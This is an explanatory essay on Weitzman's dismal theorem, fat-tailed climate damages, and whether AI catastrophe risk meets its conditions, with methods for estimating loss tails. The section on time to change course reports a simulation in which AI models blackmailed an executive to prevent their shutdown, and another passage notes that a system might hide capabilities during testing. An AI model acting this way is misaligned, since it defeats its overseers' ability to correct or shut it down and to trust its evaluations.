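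Nordhaus also criticises how Weitzman estimated the tail for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman averaged the upper percentiles of 22 studies. Nordhaus argues that if the studies are even partly independent, combining them should narrow the distribution, and that averaging percentiles does not account for this. Weitzman replied that most climate scientists regard the studies as different models rather than repeated draws from one. The median estimate of the chance of more than 6.4°C of warming was 5%, and Weitzman would still find the risk disturbing if Nordhaus's correction lowered it to 2%.

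Other objections concern the prior distribution for the unknown spread, s. Nordhaus objects that scientists learn about climate sensitivity mainly from physical principles, whereas in Weitzman's model they learn only by sampling. Millner notes that the principle of maximum entropy, a common method for representing ignorance, gives an exponential prior rather than Weitzman's power of s. With an exponential prior, the tail of log consumption no longer falls as a power, but the price is still infinite in Weitzman's normal case because the prior doesn't fall fast enough.

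### Limits on warming and consumption

Warming has an upper limit because solar energy is finite. According to Conte and Kelly, Costello and colleagues (2010) tested how much this limit matters and found that society would pay 3% to 5% of consumption to eliminate all climate damage, whether the maximum warming was 20°C or 50°C. That small range seems to answer Weitzman, since we don't need to know the exact limit.

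The result depends on a damage function in which 11°C of warming costs only 20% of output. If that loss occurs at 8.4°C instead, the answer remains insensitive only when η is below 2. With higher damage, higher risk aversion and a temperature limit of 45°C, society would pay about 10%.

*Climate Response Uncertainty and the Expected Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions* (Newbold and Daigneault, 2008) shows the same dependence for the price of one sure unit of consumption a century from now. Newbold and Daigneault calibrate three distributions to a median warming of 3°C and a 5% chance of more than 10°C. If warming is certain to be 3°C, the price is about 0.02 units today.

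| Distribution of warming | Price with a limit of 50°C | Price with a limit of 10,000°C |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma (thin tail) | – | 0.0196 |
| Lognormal | 0.0196 | 8 × 10^40 |
| Roe and Baker's climate feedback model (fat tail) | 0.0197 | 5 × 10^64 |

With a limit of 50°C, the tail adds almost nothing, but this result depends on the damage function as well as the limit. The function reduces consumption by 2.5% at 3°C and by only 34% at 50°C. Because the economy also grows by 1.5% a year, people on a planet 50°C warmer would be almost three times as rich as people today.

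Weitzman's main reply concerned the damage function. In the version of DICE he examined in 2011, 10°C of warming costs 19% of output. If output grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, equivalent to lowering annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. In Pindyck's model, the same warming reduces consumption by 91%. Weitzman cites a physiological study in which warming of about 11–12°C would expose more than half of today's population, at least once a year, to heat that kills within about six hours. He adds that DICE's damage function was never meant for such temperatures, and that no data exist to choose between the alternatives.

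The form of the damage matters as well as its size. DICE multiplies consumption by a factor that shrinks with warming, so higher consumption can easily make up for a hotter climate. If warming instead reduces welfare directly, for example by damaging health or biodiversity, the optimal emissions cuts in the same model are much larger, even with no uncertainty about temperature.

Setting a floor under consumption makes temperature limits irrelevant once consumption reaches it, but the amount society should pay to prevent warming then depends on the floor chosen. According to Conte and Kelly, Newbold and Daigneault find that society should pay 10% of consumption each year to eliminate warming if the floor is about 0.5% of current consumption, and 99% if it is one ten-millionth. Conte and Kelly interpret this to mean that the result is sensitive only to very low floors. That interpretation is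 reasonable if most people would die well before consumption fell that far, but it doesn't address how to value their deaths.

Physical evidence can support some limits. Nordhaus uses ice-core records of the last 400,000 years to argue for truncating climate sensitivity at about 12°C. In those records, carbon dioxide and temperature each raised the other, so a simple regression overstates carbon dioxide's effect on temperature and gives an upper bound on it. Millner notes that high climate sensitivity also slows the approach to the final temperature, so warming at any given date can be bounded even when eventual warming is not.

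However, neither argument limits how much consumption could be lost. Millner points out that common damage functions leave some consumption even at temperatures that would boil human blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at some finite temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes expected welfare minus infinity when η is 1 or more.

A finite willingness to pay can also lead to the same policy as an infinite one. Conte and Kelly note that eliminating carbon emissions in DICE costs 7.4% of world output. If society should pay at least that much to remove the risk, zero emissions is the optimal policy in the model, as the dismal theorem seems to imply.

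### From an infinite price to a spending decision

Larry Karp, and separately Horowitz and Lange, argued that the infinite price of the first sure unit has little direct bearing on how much to spend in total.

Karp argues that people today should not give up more than half their consumption for the future. Suppose that in the worst case future people have only what people today send them. If they receive more than half of today's consumption, they end up richer than the senders even in that case, so an extra unit would be worth more today.

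This assumes that the transfer arrives. According to Conte and Kelly's summary, Horowitz and Lange find that the best level of spending stays below 100% if the measure is likely enough to deliver consumption in sufficiently bad states. As that probability falls, the best level of spending rises, eventually to 100%.

A small example with two future states shows why performance in the worst state matters. Present consumption is 1 and η = 2. With probability q = 1%, the future brings ruin and leaves consumption of only c. Society spends a on a measure that delivers r units in the ruined state for every unit spent, and nothing otherwise. This example varies how much arrives, rather than the probability that it arrives. Leaving out terms that a doesn't affect, society maximises

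−1/(1 − a) − q/(c + ra).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = [√(qr) − c]/[r + √(qr)],

or zero if this is negative.

| Units delivered in ruin per unit spent (r) | Best spending if ruin leaves nothing | If ruin leaves 0.1% | If ruin leaves 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 23% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 45% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 76% | 52% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 0 | 0 |

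In the first row, the first unit delivered is worth 100 units today if ruin leaves 1% of consumption, 10,000 if it leaves 0.1%, and infinitely many if it leaves nothing. Yet the best level of spending changes by less than one percentage point across these cases. If the measure delivers only a hundredth as much, the best level is half of all consumption when ruin leaves nothing and zero when ruin leaves 1%. The decision therefore depends heavily on how bad ruin would be only when the measure is weak.

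The example also supports Karp's doubts about Weitzman's claim that catastrophe matters more than discounting. If society gives future welfare a weight of β, then β and the probability of ruin, q, enter the formula only as a product, so halving either has the same effect on spending. Karp found a similar balance in his own model.

Millner replies that cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but does not rule it out, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long, and so it is not a sure transfer. He supposes that consumption falls as T^(−γ) at high temperatures T. Expected welfare is then finite only if the tail index of warming is greater than γ(η − 1). That index is 1 in Roe and Baker's model, so η must be below 1.5 if γ is 2, as in DICE, and below 1.15 if γ is about 6.7, as Weitzman estimates.

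If emissions cuts raise the tail index, the result depends on whether and when the index exceeds the threshold. If it does so without cuts, ordinary analysis works. If it does so only after a certain amount of spending, society should spend at least that much. If it never does, both the price of the first unit and the willingness to pay for the whole policy are infinite. Millner thinks no one can rule out this last case as long as relative risk aversion stays constant.

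Nordhaus argues that if no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, those impacts do not affect which policy is best, however much they lower expected welfare.

### Learning and changing course

In Weitzman's two-period model, society cannot act on new information. According to Conte and Kelly, Nordhaus argues that if climate sensitivity is extremely high, temperatures will rise rapidly within fifty years and governments can then correct their policy.

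Weitzman called this an article of faith. In his 2009 reply, he estimated that about 70% of each unit of carbon dioxide people add to the atmosphere is still there after ten years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years. His 2011 article gives an example in which the concentration peaks at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stop. A century later it is still about 650, compared with 280 before the industrial revolution. Governments might therefore recognise the danger and still be unable to reverse it. But he accepted that learning could in principle decide the debate, and that economists had not yet modelled it properly.

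Kelly and Tan (2015) model a planner in a DICE-type economy who is unsure how strongly the climate amplifies warming and updates their estimate with each new temperature observation. At first, the planner cuts emissions more than one who knows the strength of this effect. Observations thin the tail of the planner's probability distribution considerably within a few decades, and the best policy then approaches the one under certainty. In a related model by Hwang and colleagues, learning takes longer, but the planner can still correct the policy.

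Conte and Kelly explain why slow learning need not be disastrous. Feedbacks that heat the planet quickly are also detected quickly, while slow ones leave more time to respond. The best temperature target also rises when the climate proves more sensitive, because each degree avoided then costs more, so a late correction doesn't have to reverse all the extra warming. These models support Nordhaus for harms that build up gradually and give a detectable signal. They are less reassuring if damage arrives suddenly after a threshold, or if the feedback that matters doesn't show up in the temperature record.

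In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) recommends research into geoengineering that could lower temperatures quickly in an emergency, making late correction possible. He considers geoengineering too risky to replace emissions cuts, but it could cut off the tail of the damage distribution after a disaster became apparent.

### What Weitzman kept and what he gave up

By 2011, Weitzman was calling the infinity a side show that had distracted people from the main problem, the lack of robust results. To show how hard it is to find a defensible limit, he takes a value of a statistical life of $10 million and an income of $50,000 a year. Avoiding one expected death is then worth 200 years of income. If there is a one-in-twenty chance of warming that would end humanity, the same rate implies that each person should give up ten years of income to remove it. He says the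 example is seriously flawed because the event lies centuries away, which lowers the figure, and would end humanity rather than one life, which raises it by an unknown amount.

Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, goes further and calls the infinite result absurd. He considers the value of cutting one more unit of carbon emissions when there is a probability p that consumption collapses to c. If the cut raises consumption by the same percentage in every state, its value is proportional to

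(1 − p)C^(1−η) + p·c^(1−η),

where C is consumption without a collapse. Taking C = 1, η = 2 and p = 1%, a collapse to 10% of consumption raises the value by 9% compared with no risk of collapse. A collapse to 1% roughly doubles it, and a collapse to 0.1% multiplies it by 11. Weitzman says that whether such outcomes matter for policy is an empirical question, and that there is very little evidence to answer it. He keeps the theorem as a warning against leaving out the tail.

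He also argued that someone who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed model's policy rather than compromise halfway. He compared this to a homeowner, who wouldn't toss a coin between two equally credible advisers who disagree about fire insurance. In Pindyck's example, however, the strength of this argument depends on the cap. Averaging the two distributions gives an expected value of 17 with a cap at 20°C, 38 with a cap at 100°C, and infinity with no cap.

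Nordhaus offers a practical test of how sensitive a decision is to the tail. A planner deciding how far buildings must stand from an earthquake fault might first consider only events with at least a 1% annual probability, then 0.1%, then 0.01%. If the best distance soon settles, the planner can ignore rarer events. If it settles slowly, the tail matters but ordinary analysis still works. If it keeps growing, no best distance exists. Most of the objections imply that a problem placed in the third case belongs in the second, and fewer imply that it belongs in the first.

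| Change to Weitzman's model | Does it remove the infinity? | Does it also remove the sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the value of an extra unit, or a floor under consumption | Yes | No, unless evidence fixes the cap or floor |
| Smooth utility function that is finite at zero | Yes | The price becomes stable in Millner's example only with low risk aversion at today's consumption |
| Thinner prior for the unknown spread | Only if it falls fast enough | No, because the data say little about very large spreads |
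| Limit on warming | Only if some consumption remains at the limit | Only if damage near the limit is mild |
| Measure that delivers reliably in the worst state | It makes spending finite, though the first unit's price can stay infinite | Yes, for the spending decision |
| Learning and later correction | Not by itself | Largely, if warning comes early enough and the harm is still avoidable |

The last two rows depend on facts about the hazard and the available responses, which an analyst can investigate without first deciding how much a civilisation is worth.

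## Whether AI risk meets the theorem's conditions

In 2009 Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the disasters that might rival extreme climate change, along with biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that could destroy the Earth. He compared only asteroids and genetically modified crops with climate change in any detail, and did not judge how the risk from computers compares.

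Weitzman's test is how far prior knowledge (k) and observation (n) together bound the damage. For asteroids, n is high because astronomers know many orbits and have a record of past collisions. An impact of a size that occurs once in 100 million years has about a one-in-500,000 chance of happening in the next two centuries, whereas Weitzman's rough guess for the chance of warming by more than 20°C was 1%. For modified crops, k is high. Countless combinations of genes have already undergone natural selection, so a plant bred to suit farmers is unlikely to overrun wild ones, and breeders can add genes that stop it reproducing. He found no comparable reassurance for the climate.

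Weitzman later discussed AI in *How does climate stack up against other worst-case scenarios?* (Wagner and Weitzman 2015), written with Gernot Wagner. They wrote that robots had never taken over the world and that the probability, if they had to give one, would be "very, very small". They added that they were not experts on risks other than climate change, and that each might have its own fat tail.

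Wagner and Weitzman's argument from lack of precedent fits badly with the 2009 test. If nobody has observed anything like an event, the number of observations, n, is low, which Weitzman had treated as a reason for wide uncertainty. Wagner and Weitzman also compare robots to strangelets. Physicists had calculated upper bounds of between 0.0000002% and 0.002% for the probability of strangelets, but Wagner and Weitzman cite no such calculation for robots.

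### What prior knowledge rules out

Diminishing returns are the best candidate for a principle that limits AI damage. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a commentary in From the New World, argues that past scientific and industrial revolutions slowed down long before anything like superintelligence, and that exponential scaling needs exponential resources. This is a reasonable prior for how capable AI systems will become. It is a weaker guide to damage, because progress could stop at a level that is already dangerous.

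AI progress had not slowed by mid-2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that the length of tasks an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. It also describes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser.

Some specialists reject the extreme scenarios. *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, who calls them science fiction. It also quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety and admits that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. That is a fair reason to doubt any particular scenario, but it doesn't set an upper limit on harm.

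*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats the same vagueness as the central problem. Regulators of a new drug know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to know its probability. The paper argues that many of the possible harms from frontier AI have not yet occurred to anyone. An analyst who can't list the outcomes can't bound them either, so k is low.

Even the natural-selection argument for modified crops is weaker where AI helps people design pathogens. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explains in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that a natural pathogen spreads less if it kills its hosts too quickly, but a designer can try to combine lethality with rapid transmission. He cites researchers who assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered, in about six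 months and for about $100,000.

### Looking for an unknown multiplier

In Weitzman's climate example, eventual warming is roughly the product of greenhouse gas emissions and climate sensitivity. Both are uncertain, but sensitivity is more open-ended. An AI equivalent would be an unknown factor that converts the amount of AI in use into harm to society as a whole.

One candidate is the number of copies of a model. Leigh repeats a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of AI to a country of 50 million geniuses, each working ten times as fast as a human. However, copies need chips, and the owners of data centres can count them. The number of copies is more like emissions than climate sensitivity, because people choose it and can measure it.

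Many businesses also depend on the same few models. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could reach thousands of insured businesses at once. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers, and point out that a failure at one provider can cause losses for many insurers at once.

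At any one date, though, market concentration can increase a loss only by a limited factor. If three equal providers had 80% of the market, each would have about 27%, so moving every user to a single provider would make the loss from one failure less than four times as large.

The speed at which an attack spreads is the closest match to Weitzman's scale parameter. Suppose an attack starts on one computer and each newly compromised computer compromises R others in the next round. After 20 rounds, the attack has reached about 10,000 computers if R is 1.5 and about 2.1 million if R is 2. A one-third increase in R multiplies the damage by about 210, just as a small error in Weitzman's parameter can change his price enormously. But the attack stops growing when it runs out of vulnerable machines, and Weitzman's parameter has no such limit.

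The analogy is also loose because nobody has defined an AI counterpart to climate sensitivity, which is a single, physically defined quantity. Weitzman could draw on 22 studies of it. Carpenter and colleagues expect attacks on infrastructure, energy systems, biology and weapons to have separate loss distributions, each with an unknown tail. An unknown multiplier is a plausible assumption for harms that spread by themselves, but researchers have not measured one.

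### Observations of systems that keep changing

More data would eventually solve Weitzman's problem for any given λ if the process generating the data stayed the same, but AI systems change too quickly for that. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are noisy.

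Meanwhile, the largest losses seem to have grown. The notable case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A falling rate of ordinary incidents is a good sign for typical losses, but we can infer little from it about the tail of the distribution.

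A simple calculation shows how change limits n. Suppose that analysts obtain m independent observations a year and that each loses half its relevance every year. However long they wait, the effective number of observations never exceeds

m(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2m.

With five observations a year, n never exceeds 10. In the earlier illustration of Weitzman's model, the price was still highly sensitive to λ after ten observations. More frequent incidents would raise the limit on n, but only to the extent that small incidents provide information about catastrophes.

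Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the error of treating the worst past event as the worst possible one. They discuss a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which a language model made little difference to teams planning a biological attack, and ask whether the same teams might later devise a deadlier weapon or find other ways to cause mass harm with language models. They add that a system might conceal some of its capabilities during testing, a difficulty that climate scientists don't face in their measurements.

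### Time to change course

Weitzman thought climate change offered somewhat more chance of correction than biotechnology because it develops slowly, even though carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time. Many AI harms offer a better chance of correction than climate change, because a company can patch or withdraw a model it hosts and no thousand-year stock of pollution remains. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it restricted access so that defenders could repair their systems first.

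Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with about ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants. With such a short cycle, developers may have time to respond if harm builds up through visible incidents. But a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a fast attack could be over before anyone has diagnosed it.

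Unlike the climate, an AI system may also interfere with people's attempts to correct it. Leigh describes a simulation by Anthropic in which a model working as an email agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most other leading models also chose blackmail most of the time in that scenario. The test was artificial, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in real use, but it counts against assuming that operators will always be able to intervene.

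The learning objection is therefore stronger for gradual AI harms than it was for climate change. It is weaker for a sudden loss of control because, as Leigh notes, nobody would be left after extinction to learn from the failure.

### Extinction as a single outcome

AI risk differs most from Weitzman's model in the case of extinction. His theorem concerns a continuum of outcomes in which people survive on less and less, whereas extinction is a single outcome with some probability p.

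Leigh expresses this by adding a survival term to the standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt,

where u(c_t) is the utility of consumption at time t and ρ is the discount rate. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession or a war lowers c_t for a time. Extinction sets S_t to zero permanently, and with it everything that would have followed. Leigh concludes that extinction differs from other disasters in structure as well as in size.

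If humanity's survival has value V, extinction has value zero and the probability of extinction is p, expected welfare is (1 − p)V. Only the average value of p matters, so an analyst who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% gets the same result as one who is sure it is 1%. That average can't exceed 1, so uncertainty about p can't produce an infinite value. Uncertainty about the scale of a continuous loss doesn't average out this way and has a much larger effect, because the widest distributions dominate the tail.

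In Weitzman's formula, the amount society should pay to remove the risk then depends on the product of p and λ, where λ is the value of civilisation's survival, and not on a tail index. At a relative risk aversion of 2, society would give up half its consumption to remove a 0.1% risk if λ is 1,000, or a 1% risk if λ is 100. Much of Weitzman's practical worry remains, because no amount of data on AI incidents would settle which λ is right.

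The dismal theorem, however, concerns the price of a unit of consumption that is certain to arrive. That price has no clear meaning for extinction, because nobody would be left to consume the unit. Weitzman avoids this problem by giving an extra unit the same very high value in every outcome below his floor, even though his utility function treats society as dead there. That convention suits a collapse with survivors better than extinction.

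Economists have argued for heavy spending on AI safety without using the theorem. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare scenarios that range from extinction to abundance and find that even a low probability of extinction can justify large investments in safety. Leigh also cites calculations by Charles Jones that use the value of a statistical life. Some support spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk even if future generations are given no weight. Leigh says this echoes the dismal theorem but does not rely on it.

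The theorem applies more naturally to a collapse that leaves survivors than to extinction. People might lose control of AI systems and live on with 10%, 1% or 0.1% of today's consumption, and nobody has data on how likely each level is. Leigh would class a collapse with no prospect of recovery with extinction. That may be right for welfare, but the survivors would still value extra consumption, so Weitzman's argument about near-zero consumption would apply to them.

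### Losses that come in every size

Cyberattacks, pandemics and infrastructure failures range from small to enormous, so a tail index is meaningful for them. Trout and colleagues give three US benchmarks: tens of billions of dollars for the 2024 outage caused by the security firm CrowdStrike, about $150 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about $20 trillion for COVID-19. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that.

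A power law is plausible for such losses because the number of victims, the length of the disruption and the knock-on failures can all vary widely and multiply one another. Published tail indices for cyber losses are already below 1. Dependence on a few providers produces a power law only if the duration or spread of the failures also varies. If one of three equal providers always failed for a day, each failure would cost about the same.

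Carpenter and colleagues instead assume in their model that catastrophic AI losses have a finite mean and a moment-generating function, which gives them a thin tail by Weitzman's definition. The assumption keeps the model tractable, but they offer no evidence for it, and it excludes the case that the theorem addresses.

Most graded losses would also fall under Weitzman's exception for risks that affect only a small part of what society owns. A failed chatbot or a one-day outage can't bring world consumption close to zero, though a severe pandemic or a long failure of several essential systems might come closer. The dismal theorem applies only when losses threaten consumption across society, even if their expected value is infinite in an unbounded dollar model.

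A model of AI catastrophes may need both a power-law tail and a separate probability of extinction. Let p now be the chance that any one event ends humanity. For losses x below the value placed on extinction,

P(X > x) = (1 − p)(x/L)^(−α) + p.

In the running example, where L is $1 billion, a graded event has about a one-in-32-million chance of exceeding $100 trillion if α is 1.5. If one event in a million ended humanity, extinction would be about thirty times as likely as a graded loss of that size. If α is 0.5, the graded chance is one in 316, and the added chance of extinction would barely change the total. A designer could not infer p from events costing a few billion dollars, even if those events gave a perfect estimate of α.

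### Candidate ceilings

World output, world wealth or the value of human lives could set a ceiling on losses to society. The figures below use round current estimates of annual world output ($120 trillion), household wealth ($500 trillion) and population (8 billion).

| Candidate ceiling | Approximate size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One year of world output | $120 trillion | Losses in later years, destroyed assets, deaths |
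| World household wealth | $500 trillion | Future wages, most public assets, deaths |
| All lives, at 100 times annual output per head | $12,000 trillion | Future generations |
| All lives, at $10 million each | $80,000 trillion | Future generations |

Annual output is a weak upper limit on damage because a disaster can last for years. The $20 trillion estimate of COVID-19's damage in the United States equals about two-thirds of a year's US output, even though the pandemic didn't destroy factories or roads.

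Wealth is closer to a limit on what anyone could pay in compensation. But it depends on today's asset prices, which would fall in a catastrophe, and it omits future wages. If world output grew by 2% a year and analysts discounted it at 5%, all future output would be worth about $4,000 trillion today. At a discount rate of 3%, it would be worth three times as much. Leigh gives 3% to 5% as the range that economists commonly use.

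The two figures for lives differ because the value of a statistical life rises with income. The $10 million figure is typical of a rich country, while 100 times world output per head is $1.5 million. If consumption is treated as equal to output, the lower figure corresponds to a λ of 100, and a λ of 1,000 would give $120,000 trillion.

Both figures extend the value of a statistical life beyond its basis, which is people's choices about small risks. Multiplying it by the whole population assumes that the same rate applies when everyone dies at once. The totals are 24 and 160 times world wealth, so they could never be paid as compensation, though they can help to value prevention.

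Counting future generations removes any practical ceiling on damages. Leigh cites one estimate of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived. Discounting would reduce their weight, but at 5% a year one life today would outweigh 8 billion lives 500 years from now, which he thinks few people would accept. Philosophers also disagree about whether people who never exist lose anything.

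Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments can avoid this dispute. In their view, a democratic government can't base its policy on counting all future generations, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't require it. A ceiling based on present lives is consistent with their position, but the ceiling is almost seven times higher at $10 million per life than at $1.5 million.

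## Estimating the tail of AI losses

Even with an agreed ceiling, a fund designer has to estimate the tail index α. Insurers with long claims records can do this from their own data. No such record exists for AI, so the designer has to borrow estimates from similar hazards and ask experts for the rest. The standard methods are fragile even with good data, and their errors often understate the risk.

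### Fitting a tail when data exist

Most storms do moderate damage, so a curve fitted to all of them mainly describes moderate storms. Conte and Kelly report that, under a normal distribution fitted to US hurricane damage, only 1% of storms should cause losses above $31.1 billion. Three of the last 71 storms up to 2017 did. If the normal curve were right, there would be about a 3.5% chance of three or more such storms, so the count alone is not conclusive. But Conte and Kelly also rejected a thin tail in a formal estimate, which put α at 2 or less.

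The better method fits a curve only to the largest losses. It starts with a mean-excess plot, which shows the average amount by which losses above a threshold u exceed it, for many values of u. If the points stay level as u rises, the tail is roughly exponential. If they climb in a straight line, the tail is probably fat.

The analyst then chooses a threshold. Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved that, for the usual loss distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The threshold should be high enough that ordinary losses don't distort the fit, but low enough to leave enough losses to fit. Analysts commonly compromise by choosing the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight.

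The generalised Pareto curve is

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ is 1/α. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the ξ and β that make the observed excesses most probable. In large samples the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. Suppose the true α is 0.7, so that ξ is 1.43. A 95% interval then excludes α = 1, the border of a finite mean, only when k reaches about 125.

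A quicker method, the Hill estimator, assumes an exact Pareto tail above u:

α = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

Its standard error is roughly α/√k, which is smaller because the assumption is stronger. Analysts repeat the calculation at different thresholds and look for a range where the estimate barely changes. Chen and Wang find such a range for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where the estimate is stable at about 0.85 for thresholds that keep roughly the largest 5% of fires or fewer.

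### How the estimate goes wrong

The mean-excess plot fails when α is 1 or below, which is the case that matters most. The analyst can still draw the plot, because any sample has a finite average excess, but the points do not settle on any true line. Chen and Wang advise using rank-based methods whenever an infinite mean is possible.

The sample mean is also usually too low. In the running example, where the smallest loss is $1 billion, an α of 1.1 gives a true mean of $11 billion. Only one event in thirty costs more than $22 billion, yet such events account for 73% of the mean. A record of thirty events has a 36% chance of including none this large, in which case its average is about $3 billion. The average stays far too low until a very large event raises it sharply.

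A single event can also move the estimate of α from above 1 to below 1. Suppose a record holds twenty losses above $1 billion and the terms ln(xᵢ/u) add up to 18. The Hill estimate is 20/18 = 1.11, which implies a mean of $10 billion. One more loss, of $100 billion, changes the estimate to 21/22.6 = 0.93, which implies an infinite mean. The 95% interval before that loss was 0.62 to 1.60, so the earlier data were already consistent with an infinite mean.

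Unfinished claims can do the same without any new event. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, explain that reinsurers often see only part of a large loss, because a policy limit cuts it off or the claim is still open. Catastrophe and liability claims can take decades to settle, and until then they give only a minimum for the final loss. For a Pareto tail, the correct estimate of α counts only completed losses in the numerator but includes every loss in the denominator. If three of the twenty losses above are still in court, the estimate falls from 1.11 to 17/18 = 0.94.

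If losses have a real upper limit, a Pareto fit without one leads to the opposite error, exaggerating the tail. Albrecher and Beirlant plot German flood losses for 1980–2013, which follow a Pareto line except in the fifteen or so worst years, when they fall below it. Using a method designed for such cases, they estimate the largest possible annual loss at 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. With only 34 years of data, though, an estimated limit may reflect the short record as much as any physical limit.

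All these formulas assume independent losses, which Leung and colleagues warn is unrealistic when many insurers are exposed to the same few AI providers. Analysts therefore have to group claims into events before estimating α. Treating a thousand claims from one outage as a thousand observations would produce a very narrow interval for α but provide almost no information about the next outage.

### Cyber and operational losses

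In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) grouped cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 this way. They used a language model to separate isolated losses from losses with a shared cause, and found more than 150 events with at least two victims each. They measured an event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year, because insurance payments stop at policy limits. The four known cyber catastrophes of the period all ranked in the top ten.

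The victim counts are consistent with a power law with a tail index α of 0.74. (The paper gives 1.74, the exponent of the density, which is one higher.) An event ten times as large is therefore about 5.5 times as rare. Such a tail has no finite mean, which Henderson and colleagues do not mention, and they consider the result encouraging for insurers. By their estimate, an event 100 times the size of the largest in the data, which they value at $200 billion, should happen about once in 206 years.

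That interval deserves little weight. It is an average over 10,000 refits to resampled data, with a standard deviation of 621 years, and averaging intervals obscures the most worrying fits, which are those with short intervals. If one fit gives an interval of 20 years and another gives 400, the average interval is 210 years. But a levy depends on the average annual frequency, which in this example is once in 38 years.

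The data also do not establish that the mean is infinite. Two distributions with finite means, a lognormal and a power law with a cut-off, fitted slightly better than the pure power law, though not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted to explore worst cases.

Converting victims to dollars adds more uncertainty. Their source puts the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at $1.7 billion, whereas Trout and colleagues put it in the tens of billions. If every loss were ten times larger, α would not change, but losses above any given dollar amount would be 5.5 times as frequent. The α estimated from victim counts does at least roughly match the earlier estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for monetary cyber losses.

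Banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed systems, are another useful comparison, because AI agents could cause similar losses. Chen and Wang report Moscadelli's 2004 estimates of α for eight lines of banking business, which range from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight are below 1, but only two significantly so. For the consequences of an α below 1, they refer to a 2006 paper by Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin on infinite-mean models of operational risk. One consequence is that a single loss dominates the total. The sum of many losses is on average only about 1/(1 − α) times the largest, or 3.3 times at α = 0.7. A bank or a fund with such losses can do well for decades and then fail because of one event.

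### Pandemics, wars and losses with a known maximum

A pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so its death toll has a finite mean even if the data suggest otherwise. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, deal with this by stretching the scale. If Y is the death toll, L the smallest toll that counts and H the world's population, they define

Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)].

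When the death toll Y is far below the population H, the transformed toll Z is almost the same as Y. With a population of 7.7 billion, a Y of 100 million gives a Z of about 100.7 million. As Y approaches H, Z grows without limit. Cirillo and Taleb can therefore fit a generalised Pareto curve with an unlimited tail to Z, and they then convert the result back into a finite mean for Y.

They apply this to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. For the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimate ξ at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which gives an α of about 0.62 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.7. Randomly changing every death toll by up to 20% left the estimate of α below 1, but the wide interval shows that the small number of epidemics is a bigger problem than the quality of the old records.

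The average toll of those 25 epidemics is 13.9 million, and Cirillo and Taleb estimate the true mean at 20.1 million. The gap is probably larger, because their estimate matches a scale parameter meant for all 72 epidemics. With the scale they fitted above the threshold, the same formula gives about 57 million. They had developed the method for wars, and in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) the estimated true mean is almost three times the sample mean when the threshold is low.

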